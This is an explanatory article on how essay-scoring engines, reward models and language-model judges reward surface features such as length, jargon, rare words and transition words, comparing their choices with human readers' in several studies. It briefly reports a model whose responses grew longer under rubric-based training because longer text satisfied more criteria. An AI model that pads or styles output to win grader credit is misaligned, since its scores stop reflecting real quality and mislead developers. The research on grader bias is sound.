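# Surface features of style that raise scores from essay engines, reward models and language-model judges

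## How does a grader come to reward a surface feature?

An automated grader is software that gives a text a mark or a verdict. Essay engines grade student essays, usually by measuring features of the text and adding up the measurements with fixed weights. The best documented is e-rater, used since 1999 by Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL. Reward models give each chatbot response a numerical score, and developers train the chatbot to produce responses that score higher. LLM judges are large language models prompted to score a text or choose the better of two. Reward models and LLM judges are together called preference models.

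A grader's construct is the quality it is meant to measure, such as writing ability or helpfulness. No program measures a construct directly, so graders work from wording and layout. Some features, such as long words or bullet points, accompany quality often enough to earn credit, even though they are not quality themselves. Such a feature is a surface proxy, or cue for short. Testing specialists call a cue construct-irrelevant when it changes a score without being part of the construct.

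Complaints about such cues often mix three claims that need different evidence: that texts with more of the cue get higher scores, that adding the cue to a text raises its score, and that the increase doesn't match what human readers would want. Students who use long words may also argue well, so essays with long words would score higher even if swapping long words into a weak essay did nothing for its score. A cue may also raise scores for a reason that readers share. Most people, for example, would rather have a recipe as numbered steps.

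### Trins and proxes

Computers have scored essays by measuring stand-ins for quality for about sixty years. Ellis Page of the University of Connecticut began Project Essay Grade in December 1964, and his 1967 paper, *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, set out its vocabulary and first results. A *trin* is a variable of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as aptness of word choice. A *prox* is something a computer can measure as an approximation or correlate of a trin, such as the proportion of words that do not appear on a list of common ones. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Les Perelman of MIT, a long-standing critic of machine scoring, illustrates the weakness of this approach with an analogy. A house with three walls of books probably belongs to a well-read person, he writes, but interior decorators can buy books by the shelf-foot.

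Page took 272 essays by American pupils in grades 8 to 12 and had at least four teachers judge each one independently. Clerks typed the essays onto punch cards, and a program counted 30 proxes. Page then fitted a multiple regression, a formula that adds up the 30 counts with whatever weights best reproduce the teachers' marks. The fitted scores correlated with the marks at .71, so they accounted for about half of the variation in them. These are some of the 30:

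| Feature | Correlation with teachers' marks | Regression weight |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of word lengths (standard deviation) | .53 | .30 |
| Mean word length | .51 | .12 |
| Words on a list of common words | −.48 | −.07 |
| Commas | .34 | .09 |
| Essay length in words | .32 | .32 |
| Spelling errors | −.21 | −.13 |
| Connective words | .18 | −.02 |
| Number of paragraphs | .06 | −.11 |

The two columns differ a good deal. A correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely one feature goes with the marks when the other features are free to vary. A regression weight measures how many standard deviations the predicted mark moves when one feature rises by one standard deviation and the other 29 stay fixed. Features that overlap split the credit. Suppose the formula used only mean word length and common words, and the two correlated at −.80. (The −.80 is invented, but essays with long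 words do tend to have fewer common ones.) The weight for word length would be (.51 − .48 × .80) / (1 − .80²), or .35, and the weight for common words would be −.20. With 30 features in the formula, Page's weights were closer to zero still, at .12 and −.07. The weight for connective words was zero. Essays with more of them got better marks, but among essays that matched on the other features, more connectives didn't raise the predicted mark. Length had both a correlation and a weight of .32, so its overlap with the other features had, on balance, no effect on its weight.

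Neither column shows how scores would change if a pupil revised an essay to use longer words. Once the program's weights are fixed, its score changes by the weight times the change in the feature, but how the teachers would respond remains unknown. Page also compared two essays by the same pupils, written about a month apart, and found that mean word length correlated at .62 between them. Word length is therefore a habit of the writer, and the teachers may have been rewarding other things that writers with this habit do well.

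Page said openly that he wanted to simulate the human mark and was not much concerned with how people arrive at it. The simulation worked. When he tested weights from 138 essays on 138 essays by other pupils, the correlations among four human judges and the computer all lay between .44 and .61, and he titled the table "Which One is the Computer?" The same 30 counts also predicted teachers' separate ratings of ideas (.72), mechanics (.69) and creativity (.71) in a further set of 256 essays. Counts of commas and letters do not measure ideas, so either pupils with ideas also tend to write in a certain way, or a teacher's general impression of an essay affects every rating. The correlations cannot distinguish between these explanations.

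### How three kinds of grader arrive at a score

E-rater is a direct descendant of Page's program with a shorter list. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe ten features, which cover errors, style, organisation, development and vocabulary. The engine measures each feature, standardises it by subtracting the average for a reference set of essays and dividing by the standard deviation, takes a weighted average, and stretches the result to fit the marking scale:

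score = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

Each z is a standardised feature and each w is its weight, while a and b set the scale, normally so that the engine's scores have the same mean and spread as a single human rater's. The weights can come from a regression on human marks, as Page's did, or experts can set them. Attali and Burstein found that weights that were not statistically optimal did no worse. This kind of grader rewards a feature because a person included it and its weight is positive.

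Nobody hands a reward model a list. It is typically a language model that developers have adapted to output one number, and they adjust it until its numbers reproduce people's choices between pairs of responses. The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If response A has reward r(A) and response B has reward r(B), then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

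The predicted probability that a person will prefer one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the first response's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. In training, the model learns to reward any feature that helps to predict the choices recorded in the labels, whatever the reason it helps. Researchers then have to find out which features the model has learned to reward, and they use counts similar to Page's. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that produce bold type.

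The formula also helps explain how a slight human preference can become a strong one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports an estimate that a rule of favouring the longer response reproduces 57.1% of human choices in Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the responses of two chatbots. A reward model that scored responses only on which was longer would fit those choices by giving the longer one an advantage of ln(.571/.429), or about 0.29, because the formula converts a gap of 0.29 into a probability of 57.1%. That probability accurately reflects how often people chose the longer response, but a developer who uses the model to pick the better response takes the one with the higher score, which would be the longer one every time. Real reward models also respond to many other features, which dilutes the effect, but a small advantage for length still decides between responses that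 are otherwise close.

An LLM judge works from a prompt and has no scoring formula. The prompt used in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge a query and two responses, asks which response is better, allows "Tie" as an answer and requests a brief justification. It lists no criteria, so the meaning of "better" comes from the judge's earlier training, which for most chat models includes training on preferences of the kind just described. The alternative is to put a rubric, a written list of what earns credit, in the prompt. ETS similarly gives its human raters a scale for TOEFL essays that mentions organisation, development and accurate English.

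A rubric narrows the judge's discretion, but surface features can still affect the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a case in which a model's responses grew longer even though developers trained it against rubrics. Criteria requiring something to be present carried 90.2% of the rubric weight, and longer responses satisfied more of them. A rambling response has more chances to mention a required point. Longer responses did not satisfy more of the criteria requiring something to be absent.

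### Why length gets into almost everything

A longer text has more of nearly anything one can count, including commas, connectives, rare words, paragraphs and mistakes. So if longer texts get higher scores, length is a confounder, and almost every raw count will correlate with scores whether or not the feature being counted matters.

Attali and Burstein write that when ETS built e-rater V.2, they took great care to find measures "relatively independent of essay length". They point out that a program that only counted words would agree with human raters almost as well as a second human does, but would clearly not be valid. E-rater therefore measures errors, for instance, as a rate per word. Length still affects this rate, as Attali and Burstein acknowledge, because the engine adds one to each error count before dividing, to make the statistics of error-free essays easier to handle. A flawless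 essay of 200 words gets an error rate of 1/200, twice the 1/400 given to a flawless essay of 400 words.

Perelman thinks the effort failed. He argues chiefly, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, that e-rater's two most heavily weighted features are in practice the number of parts in an essay and the length of those parts, which multiply to give the length of the essay. He also notes that of 16 computer-generated nonsense essays that received e-rater's top mark, 14 were between 950 and 999 words long. That count is weak evidence without the lengths of lower-scoring essays for comparison.

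ETS's studies fall between the two positions. Chodorow and Burstein (2004), in *Beyond Essay Length*, found that the 1999 version of e-rater explained little of the variation in human marks beyond what length alone would predict, and that a later version depended on length less. Attali (2007), in *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, found that giving all features equal weight produced scores that were just as reliable and had a significantly lower correlation with length. This last result suggests that the dispute arises because Attali and Burstein's claim concerns each feature taken singly, while Perelman's concerns the total score. Features that each correlate weakly with length can add up to a total that correlates strongly with it, especially when the weights come from the marks of people who reward length themselves.

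Human graders often give longer essays higher marks, at least under time pressure. Perelman combines data from several tests and finds that length accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in marks when students have 25 minutes, about 20% when they have an hour, and 10% or less when they have 72 hours. The tests also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of time, but the pattern makes sense. When students have 25 minutes and an unfamiliar topic, how much they write may well partly reflect their ability.

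It is harder to tell whether essay length reflects enough skill to justify the credit it receives. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, first by analysing 2,389 TOEFL essays by German and Swiss students whose English proficiency had been measured separately with reading and listening tests. Proficiency and background variables explained 38% of the variation in the trained raters' scores, and adding essay length raised this to 62%. Length therefore mattered a great deal beyond general command of English, which looks like bias, unless length reflects some writing skill that the tests missed.

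Fleckenstein and colleagues then gave 84 trainee teachers essays of three lengths, chosen so that long, medium and short essays had the same range of expert scores. The trainees gave the longer essays lower marks, averaging 2.70 against 3.11 for the short ones, and most of the gap was among weak essays. This could mean that trainees penalise length. Fleckenstein and colleagues also consider the opposite reading. If the experts give too much credit for length, a long essay with an expert score of 2 is really worse than a short essay with the same score, and the trainees noticed. The researchers favour the experts' judgement and think length is partly a fair sign of quality in timed writing. The study can't show which reading is right, because the short and long essays were different essays by different students. What human readers would want depends on which readers they are and on the task.

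### Correlation and counterfactual pairs

To find out whether a cue itself moves a score, one needs a counterfactual pair, meaning two versions of a text that differ in that cue and, as nearly as possible, in nothing else. Language models have made such pairs easy to produce, since one can tell a model to rewrite a response with more jargon and leave the rest alone. However, the model will also change other features of the text.

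Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrate the problem and a remedy with film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much an opening vowel affected a reward model's score. The effect should be zero. One review, full of typos and beginning with "It", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, unasked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite, an opening vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to begin with a vowel again, and that version also scored −5.6. Both rewrites were free of typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero.

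Rewriting twice cancels the rewriter's stray changes if those changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and the reward for them simply adds to the reward for the cue. The first condition is hard to meet for length, because a model that has to lengthen a text must find something to add. In one of the sample pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the longer version of a plain sentence on the benefits of exercise also has more technical wording and new facts about cortisol and thirty minutes a day.

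Their study is nonetheless the fullest comparison of preference models with people on these cues, and later sections draw on it often. It covers five cues: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness. The researchers used 100 queries for each cue. They took the queries for length, structure and jargon from Chatbot Arena, and generated opinionated questions for sycophancy. The queries for vagueness were mostly questions about language-technology research. GPT-4o wrote a response to each query, rewrote it to add the cue, and rewrote it again to remove the cue. The two rewrites form the pair.

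Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. They were online workers in the United States and Britain, except for vagueness, which three of the authors judged because it required expertise. The graders were four reward models and three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The four reward models were trained on the same collection of preferences, whose labels the authors also searched for the five cues, so their results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. GPT-4o judged text that it had written. The appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but it leaves the real wording uncertain.

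Two measures come out of this. Number the pairs 1 to N. Let m(i) be 1 if the grader prefers the version with more of the cue in pair i, and 0 if it does not, where "prefers" means only that this version gets the higher score or the verdict. Let h(i) be the same for the human majority. Then

skew = [m(1) + m(2) + … + m(N)] / N

miscalibration = [|m(1) − h(1)| + |m(2) − h(2)| + … + |m(N) − h(N)|] / N

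Skew is the share of pairs in which the grader prefers the text with the cue, and human skew is the same share for people. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the grader and people disagree.

Skew and miscalibration can give very different impressions. Suppose one version in each of ten pairs has more jargon. A model chooses the jargon version in pairs 1 to 6, and the human majority chooses it in pairs 4 to 9. Both have a skew of 60%, which could suggest that the model matches human preferences exactly. But they agree on the jargon version in only three pairs (4, 5 and 6) and on the plain version in one (pair 10). They disagree on the other six, so miscalibration is also 60%. Two graders who each chose the jargon version at random 60% of the time would disagree on only 48% of pairs on average. The flattery pairs showed a milder mismatch, with reward models and people having similar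 skews but disagreeing on about 40% of pairs.

Miscalibration can also understate a model's errors, because when both parties nearly always choose the same version, they can rarely disagree. If both skews are 90%, miscalibration cannot exceed 20%, however badly the model handles the exceptions.

The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The models' rate is not far above the 50% expected by chance, but it is a fault because people mostly disliked this padding. Reber and colleagues, using other reward models and average rewards instead of shares of pairs, concluded that much of the "length bias" in earlier work may be an artifact of naive comparisons. The two findings are compatible, since in both, lengthening a text raises its reward less than raw correlations suggest.

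The human figure for length, 33.7%, is 30 of the 89 pairs that remained after ties and split votes were removed from the original 100. Its margin of error is about ten points either way, which still leaves it well below 60.1%. The votes on individual pairs are much less reliable. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement on length, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, which means that only 14 of the 89 pairs were unanimous. For vagueness, 56 of 98 were. If each reader agrees with the wider public 65% of the time, a majority of three will match the public about 72% of the time, and a model that matched the public perfectly would still show 28% miscalibration. Some of the measured miscalibration is therefore noise in the votes, especially for length.

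Researchers have found ways to identify bias that require more evidence than a single disagreement with human readers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) retains a cue as a possible bias only if the model's choice goes against a clear human preference and the cue also passes a counterfactual test in both directions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses mathematics questions instead of human votes, since a correct answer stays correct at any length. Each question has a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer, and a correct answer that a model has padded to an average of 477 words. If the incorrect answer beats one of the correct answers but loses to the other, the grader has made a mistake because of length.

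## Do rare words and jargon raise the score?

Rare words and jargon raise the score in e-rater, because two of its ten features measure how rare and how long an essay's words are. Attali and Burstein call these features vocabulary and word length. Vocabulary uses the Standardized Frequency Index, which rates words by how often they appear in a large collection of text. A word rates ten points lower than one that is ten times as common, and a word that appears once in a million words would rate 40. Using words with lower ratings raises the essay's score. Word length is the mean number of characters per word.

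Neither word length nor word rarity measures whether a word fits. The sentence "Schools should teach children how to spend money well" averages 5.0 letters per word. Changing two words gives "Schools should instruct children how to spend money prudently", which means much the same but averages 5.9. A student using a thesaurus carelessly might write "Academies should indoctrinate juveniles how to disburse currency salubriously", which averages 7.7 and uses rarer words. The two features would give this last version the most credit, even though indoctrinating isn't teaching, "salubriously" means healthily, and the grammar is wrong.

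E-rater's error features might reduce that credit. The software behind them looks for pairs of adjacent words that occur much less often than expected from edited prose, and "juveniles how" could be such a pair. But in studies that Perelman cites, the classroom version of this software found only about 25% of preposition errors and 40% of article errors.

The possible gain is limited because the two word features have small weights. Attali and Burstein fitted weights for ten sets of essays, from sixth-grade schoolwork to the TOEFL and the GMAT, the business-school admission test. Neither word feature got more than 10% of the weight in any set, while organisation averaged over 20%. Human scores in these data had a standard deviation of 1.31 on a six-point scale, and e-rater stretches its weighted average to match that spread. If the weighted average had a standard deviation of 0.6 before stretching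 (an invented but plausible figure), the stretch would multiply it by about 2.2. With a 10% weight, an essay that rose by one standard deviation on vocabulary alone would gain roughly 0.10 × 2.2, or about 0.2 points. The same rise in word length would add another 0.2.

Human scores in these data were only loosely related to word length. The correlation was .33 in eighth grade, .21 for one GMAT task and below .10 in seventh grade, compared with the .51 that Page found in the 1960s. Part of the difference may be that Page's sample mixed pupils from grades 8 to 12, and older pupils probably use longer words and also write better essays. Attali and Burstein compared essays on the same prompt within a single grade.

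### Rare words and the vocabulary of the topic

A rare synonym can also lose credit, because two further e-rater features compare an essay's words with those in a sample of scored essays on the same prompt. E-rater first gives each word i in the essay a weight, leaving out some function words such as "the":

W(i) = (F(i) / MaxF) × log(N / N(i))

Here F(i) is the number of times the word appears in the essay, and MaxF is the count for the essay's most frequent word. N is the number of essays in the sample, and N(i) is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in every sample essay can't help distinguish good essays from bad ones, and it gets a weight of zero because log(1) is zero.

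E-rater calculates similar weights, W(i, s), for all the sample essays at each score level s, usually from 1 to 6. It then measures how closely the essay's weights match each level's with a cosine:

cosine = Σ W(i) × W(i, s) / (√Σ W(i)² × √Σ W(i, s)²)

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of weights are in the same proportions, and 0 when the essay and the sample have no weighted words in common. One feature is the score level whose sample has the highest cosine with the essay, and the other is the essay's cosine with the sample from the top level.

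Suppose that only two words count in an essay about teaching children to handle money. "Spend" is its most frequent word, with four uses, and appears in 300 of 600 sample essays. "Savings" has two uses and appears in 60. With logarithms to base 10, the weights are 1 × 0.30 = 0.30 for "spend" and 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 for "savings". If the top level's weights for these words are 0.30 and 0.60, the cosine is almost exactly 1. The student then changes every "spend" to "disburse", which appears in six sample essays, none of them top-scoring. The new word has a weight of 1 × 2 = 2 but matches nothing at the top level, so the cosine falls to 0.22. In a real essay, hundreds of other words would make the drop smaller, but the cosine would still fall. Swapping topic words for rare synonyms therefore helps with the vocabulary feature but hurts with these two.

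The strength of this protection depends on the weights of the two topic features, which together averaged 15%. The cosine with the top level had a weight of zero in three of the seven school grades. Attali and Burstein found that e-rater agreed with human raters about as well without either feature, so a testing programme could drop both and lose the protection.

Topic features could also reward a student for padding an essay with words from the prompt. A patent granted to ETS, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), describes a test for this. Software scores a batch of essays, adds a fixed number of prompt words to each, and scores them again. The average rise is the "score lift". E-rater's formula should keep the lift small, because prompt words probably appear in most of the sample essays and so have little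 weight.

### How much does substitution gain?

In *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)* (2014), Bejar, Flor and colleagues at ETS replaced some of the words in essays with longer, less common ones. According to Perelman, replacing 5% of the words raised scores only modestly.

Perelman objects that too few words were replaced. Five per cent is ten words in a 200-word essay, and he argues that students can memorise long, rare words and use many more of them. His own nonsense essays were full of such words and e-rater scored them highly, but they were also very long. If each of ten replacements adds five letters, the mean word length of a 200-word essay rises by only a quarter of a letter, compared with 0.9 letters for the two replacements in the sentence about schools.

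The objection is fair, but the effect of replacing 5% of the words gives some idea of what replacing more would do. Mean word length rises in proportion to the number of replacements, and e-rater's score is a weighted sum, so replacing 20% should gain about four times as much from word length. The total gain would grow more slowly if clumsy substitutions caused errors or moved the essay away from the vocabulary of its topic.

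The GRE limits the gain further. According to the ETS description that Perelman quotes, a human also scores each essay, and the final score is the average of the two if they closely agree. A student who gained 0.4 points from e-rater and nothing from the human would therefore gain 0.2. If the two scores disagree, a second person scores the essay and e-rater's score no longer counts, so using many rare words could gain the student nothing.

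### Jargon in chatbot responses

Reward models could learn to reward jargon from the preferences they train on. To build their jargon pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write one version in advanced terminology for a technically proficient audience and another in everyday language. Their example of everyday language is a sentence about how exercise helps keep blood pressure and body weight healthy. The jargon version uses the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis" (the breakdown of fat in fat cells).

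The reward models chose the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs on average, while the human majority chose it in 20.9% (19 of the 91 pairs with a clear majority). People clearly disliked the jargon, but on average it did not raise the reward and made little difference to the models' choices. An average near 50% can also hide models with opposite preferences.

Miscalibration on these pairs was above 50%, among the highest for any cue in the study. If the models' choices and people's were unrelated, they would disagree on

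0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 = 0.485

or about 49% of pairs. The reward models therefore did no better than chance at picking out the cases where people wanted the technical wording. The three LLM judges departed from human choices most on length and vagueness, so jargon was not their main weakness.

The training labels did little to make the models penalise jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues searched 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. Where only one of the two responses contained jargon, the label favoured that response 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that rate corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.18, which other differences between the responses can easily outweigh.

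People may have disliked jargon more in this study than they would elsewhere, because the readers were online workers and GPT-4o had written the plain versions for non-experts. A cardiologist asking about blood pressure might well choose differently. The sentence about fat cells also names a mechanism that the plain version doesn't, so a reader could prefer it for its content or reject it for going beyond the question.

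### Hard words in research papers

Technical language is more appropriate in research papers, and language models may respond to it there too. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated peer review for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It compared 100 papers by human authors with 100 on the same topics written by models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The machine-written papers contained predicted results, because running real experiments would have taken too long. One of the models, R1, generated the ideas for the machine-written papers and also acted as reviewers and chair, scoring all the papers from 1 to 10. The machine-written papers averaged 6.21, compared with 5.94 for the human ones.

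Across all 200 papers, the score correlated at .19 with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, a standard estimate of how many years of schooling a text demands:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula combines sentence difficulty and word difficulty. It gave the machine-written papers a higher average grade than the human papers, 13.3 against 11.5, even though their sentences were shorter, at 9.3 words against 11.8, so their words must have averaged about 0.23 more syllables. Longer sentences went with slightly lower scores (−.14), so the correlation for word difficulty alone may well be stronger than .19. Vocabulary variety, the share of a paper's words that are distinct, correlated with scores at .28. However, that share falls as a text gets longer, and the human papers were longer.

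All of these correlations combine human and machine-written papers, which makes them hard to interpret. The machine-written papers had harder words and higher scores, so a positive correlation would appear even if word difficulty made no difference to scores within either group. R1 might, for example, have scored the machine-written papers higher for their organisation rather than their long words.

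In a more direct test, Li and colleagues told a language model to rephrase human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. At a polishing level of 40%, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Some of that gain could have come from the second review alone, because the papers started below the average for all 100 human papers, and papers with low scores tend to do a little better when reviewed again. But scores rose with the amount of polishing, which a second review alone wouldn't explain. Polishing does raise the score, but this test doesn't isolate the effect of hard words, because polishing also made the vocabulary more varied and the text shorter.

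Li and colleagues also had people compare whole papers. They picked the 15 pairs in which the machine-written paper had the largest lead and showed each pair to two people with graduate training in computer science. The readers chose the human-written paper in 17 of 30 judgements and the machine-written paper in 10, with three ties. Thirty judgements are too few to establish that people prefer the human-written papers, but they do suggest that R1's large leads didn't reflect a difference obvious to readers. However, pairs picked for their extreme scores will tend to include some of the reviewer's worst mistakes.

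### Do human readers like long words?

Writers often assume that rare words and jargon raise the score. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, the psychologist Oppenheimer (2006) polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Nearly two-thirds said they had used a thesaurus to do this. He then tested whether complicated language has that effect.

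Oppenheimer's first experiment closely resembles the ETS substitution test, but with people as the graders and many more words replaced. He took excerpts from six personal statements for graduate study in English literature and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, where a suitable longer one existed. For a moderate version, he replaced every third such word. Seventy-one students each read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant, and said how confident they were. On a scale from −7 (certain rejection) to 7 (certain admission), the originals averaged 0.67, the moderate versions −0.17 and the heavy versions −2.1. The students also found the altered texts harder to read, and this difficulty accounted for much of the drop.

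An automatic thesaurus makes mistakes, so readers may have been penalising misused words rather than long ones. Oppenheimer's third experiment tested this by reversing the substitution, replacing words of nine or more letters with shorter synonyms in a sociology dissertation abstract that had an unusually high share of long words. Readers rated the simplified version's author as more intelligent, at 4.80 on a seven-point scale against 4.26 for the original. If mechanical replacement were the problem, the simplified version should have done worse. In the second experiment, readers rated Descartes as more intelligent in a plain translation than in a complex one, whether or not they knew he was the author, although the plain version may just have been a better translation.

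The evidence is weaker than its consistent direction suggests. Oppenheimer reports all three effects as significant at the 5% level, but his test statistics correspond to p-values of about .09, .06 and .05 in the usual two-sided test. In the first experiment, the moderate version did not differ reliably from either of the others. Readers may therefore barely react to a few long words, and the ETS study made an even smaller change.

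Page's teachers gave higher marks to essays with longer words, but Oppenheimer's readers marked text down when long words were added. These findings are compatible because Page compared different pupils, whereas Oppenheimer changed the words while keeping the writer and the ideas the same. Able writers tend to know more words, and Oppenheimer himself cites a study in which students who used more long words in class assignments had higher SAT scores and exam grades.

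A grader can learn to reward long words even if readers penalize them. Suppose readers add 1 point for each standard deviation of a writer's ability and subtract 0.2 for each standard deviation of word length, and that ability and word length correlate at .6. An essay whose words are one standard deviation longer than average will, on average, come from a writer 0.6 standard deviations more able, so its expected mark is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points higher. If a writer lengthens the words of a finished essay by one standard deviation and changes nothing else, readers will lower the mark by 0.2. A grader that learned from natural essays, with no other measure of ability, would raise it by 0.4.

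The training labels slightly favoured responses with jargon when the responses also differed in other ways, but readers rejected jargon in about four out of five pairs when the responses were otherwise roughly the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that readers notice jargon more when it is the main difference. Jargon in ordinary responses may also often accompany expert knowledge, which readers value.

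Vocabulary is still relevant to some tests. Perelman summarises a defence of e-rater by Paul Deane of ETS, who treats vocabulary as a basic skill that writers must master to free their attention for argument and audience. The case is strongest for a test of English as a foreign language, which should measure, among other things, whether a writer knows the word "prudently" and uses it correctly. But e-rater's two word features reward that correct use and also reward using "salubriously" to mean "well", which shows that the writer doesn't know the word.

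## Do transition words and stock phrases raise the score?

There is little evidence that adding transition words such as "however" and "therefore" raises an essay engine's score, although people often claim that it does. In Page's data, the number of connectives (words that link statements) correlated only weakly with teachers' marks, at .18, and had a regression weight of about zero.

Essay length, which correlated at .32 with the marks, could produce this pattern by itself. If length and connectives correlated at .56 (an invented figure), a formula with only those two features would give connectives a weight of zero, because .32 × .56 is about .18, the same as the correlation between connectives and marks. The real explanation may be more complicated, since Page transformed his counts before analysing them. Pupils were also much less consistent in their use of connectives than in their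 use of long words. The number of connectives in one essay correlated at only .24 with the number in another essay by the same pupil, compared with .62 for mean word length.

Stock phrases mattered even less. Donald Marcotte, who worked with Page, wrote a program to find clichés and concluded that the usual ones were largely irrelevant to the teachers' judgements.

### Cue words in e-rater

The first e-rater counted connectives directly. Burstein, Kukich and colleagues describe the 1998 prototype in *Enriching Automated Essay Scoring Using Discourse Marking*. Most of its 57 features concerned discourse, meaning how an essay's statements fit together. The program looked for cue words and phrases from a list and labelled each by its usual function. "In conclusion" marked a summary, "such as" introduced a detail, and "also" could begin a parallel argument. Further rules screened out other uses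 of the same words. Burstein and Chodorow explain in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* that "first" counted when it introduced a point but not in "the first time I went to Europe".

ETS used stepwise regression, which selects the features that best predict human scores, to build a separate formula for each essay question. For 14 of 15 questions, the selected features included the number of words and phrases that develop an argument, such as "because" and "for example". This count was also among the five most common features in the 75 formulas that e-rater was using by 1999.

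Page's formula included essay length and e-rater's did not, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the weight of almost zero in his regression. Burstein and colleagues left length out because it doesn't define competent writing and students can easily learn to write more. However, the raw total of cue words also rises with length, so e-rater's regression could have selected the total as a substitute for length. The total would then help predict scores even if human raters paid no attention to cue words.

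Cue words could affect the score in a second way, because the prototype used them to divide an essay into separate arguments. It compared the vocabulary of each argument with that of essays at each score level, and gave the argument the score of the closest level. It then combined the results:

topic score = (sum of argument scores + n) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of arguments. If the program finds two arguments that each score 4, the topic score is (8 + 2) / 3, or 3.3. If it finds four such arguments, the topic score is (16 + 4) / 5, or 4. A student might therefore have raised this score by adding "First" and "Second" to points already in the essay, as long as the resulting shorter arguments still scored the same.

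The adjustment was a reasonable attempt to match human raters, who tended to score essays with only one or two arguments slightly below the average of their argument scores, and essays with many arguments slightly above it. But the raters were presumably responding to how many points a student made, while the program counted points by looking for words and grammatical patterns that often introduce them.

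Burstein and colleagues argue that dividing essays in this way improved scoring. The topic score came within one point of a human score 82% of the time, compared with 69% for a method that treated the essay as a single list of words. But the two methods also weighted words differently, so the improvement may have little to do with cue words. A rate of 82% is also easy to reach. Burstein and Chodorow calculate that giving a 4 to every essay on the GMAT, the source of 13 of the 15 sets, would achieve about 83%. The full e-rater did better, at 87% to 94%.

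None of the ten features in e-rater V.2 counts connectives, but connectives can still affect the score indirectly, because the organisation score depends on which parts of an essay the software recognises. *Finding the WRITE Stuff* (Burstein, Marcu and Knight, 2003) describes a system that identifies parts such as the thesis, main points and conclusion. An earlier program that looked only for thesis statements used a sentence's position, words common in such statements, and the relations between parts of the text. In a system of this kind, "In conclusion" could help the software recognise a conclusion and so raise the organisation score. A second "in conclusion" would add nothing, nor would a "however" that left the labels unchanged.

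Some newer engines are neural networks, which learn their own features from scored essays. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!*, Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020) note that earlier researchers had blamed inflated scores partly on transitional and canned phrases. They tested two neural engines, SkipFlow and MANN, by dividing each essay's score among its words. For a question about censorship in libraries, connectives like "however" and "therefore" were not among the words that contributed most to either engine's scores. SkipFlow mostly gave "but" no credit and counted "or" against the essay.

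These lists cover a few words and one question, and they don't show how adding "however" to an essay would change its score. More generally, the order of the most important words had little effect on either engine's scores. "The river flooded, therefore the road closed" stops making sense if the two clauses are swapped, so an engine that largely ignores order will have trouble telling a correct "therefore" from an incorrect one.

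### Shell language

Students can also memorise whole sentences that contain transitions. This kind of prepared phrasing, called shell language, frames an argument and fits almost any essay. For example, "There are a number of arguments in favour of my stance" would work in an essay about taxes or zoos. Shell language adds both length and transitions, so it could raise a score for either reason.

Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, investigated the effect of shell language on GRE scores. They used software to detect it in more than 200,000 essays and compared the results with the judgement of two scoring experts. They concluded that the software worked well and used it to choose essays for rescoring. They found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores. The new scores were lower, but they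 attributed this to lenient scoring the first time.

The result doesn't show how memorising shell language would affect a student's score. The researchers did not compare scores for the same essay with and without shell language. They compared the original scores with new ones, and that comparison would miss the effect if shell language impressed both sets of raters equally.

The study may also be better evidence about people than about e-rater. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) reports that e-rater served as a check on human scores in the GRE before its 2012 revision, and examines why the two kinds of score differed for some groups of test takers. Human raters appeared to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater added up weighted features.

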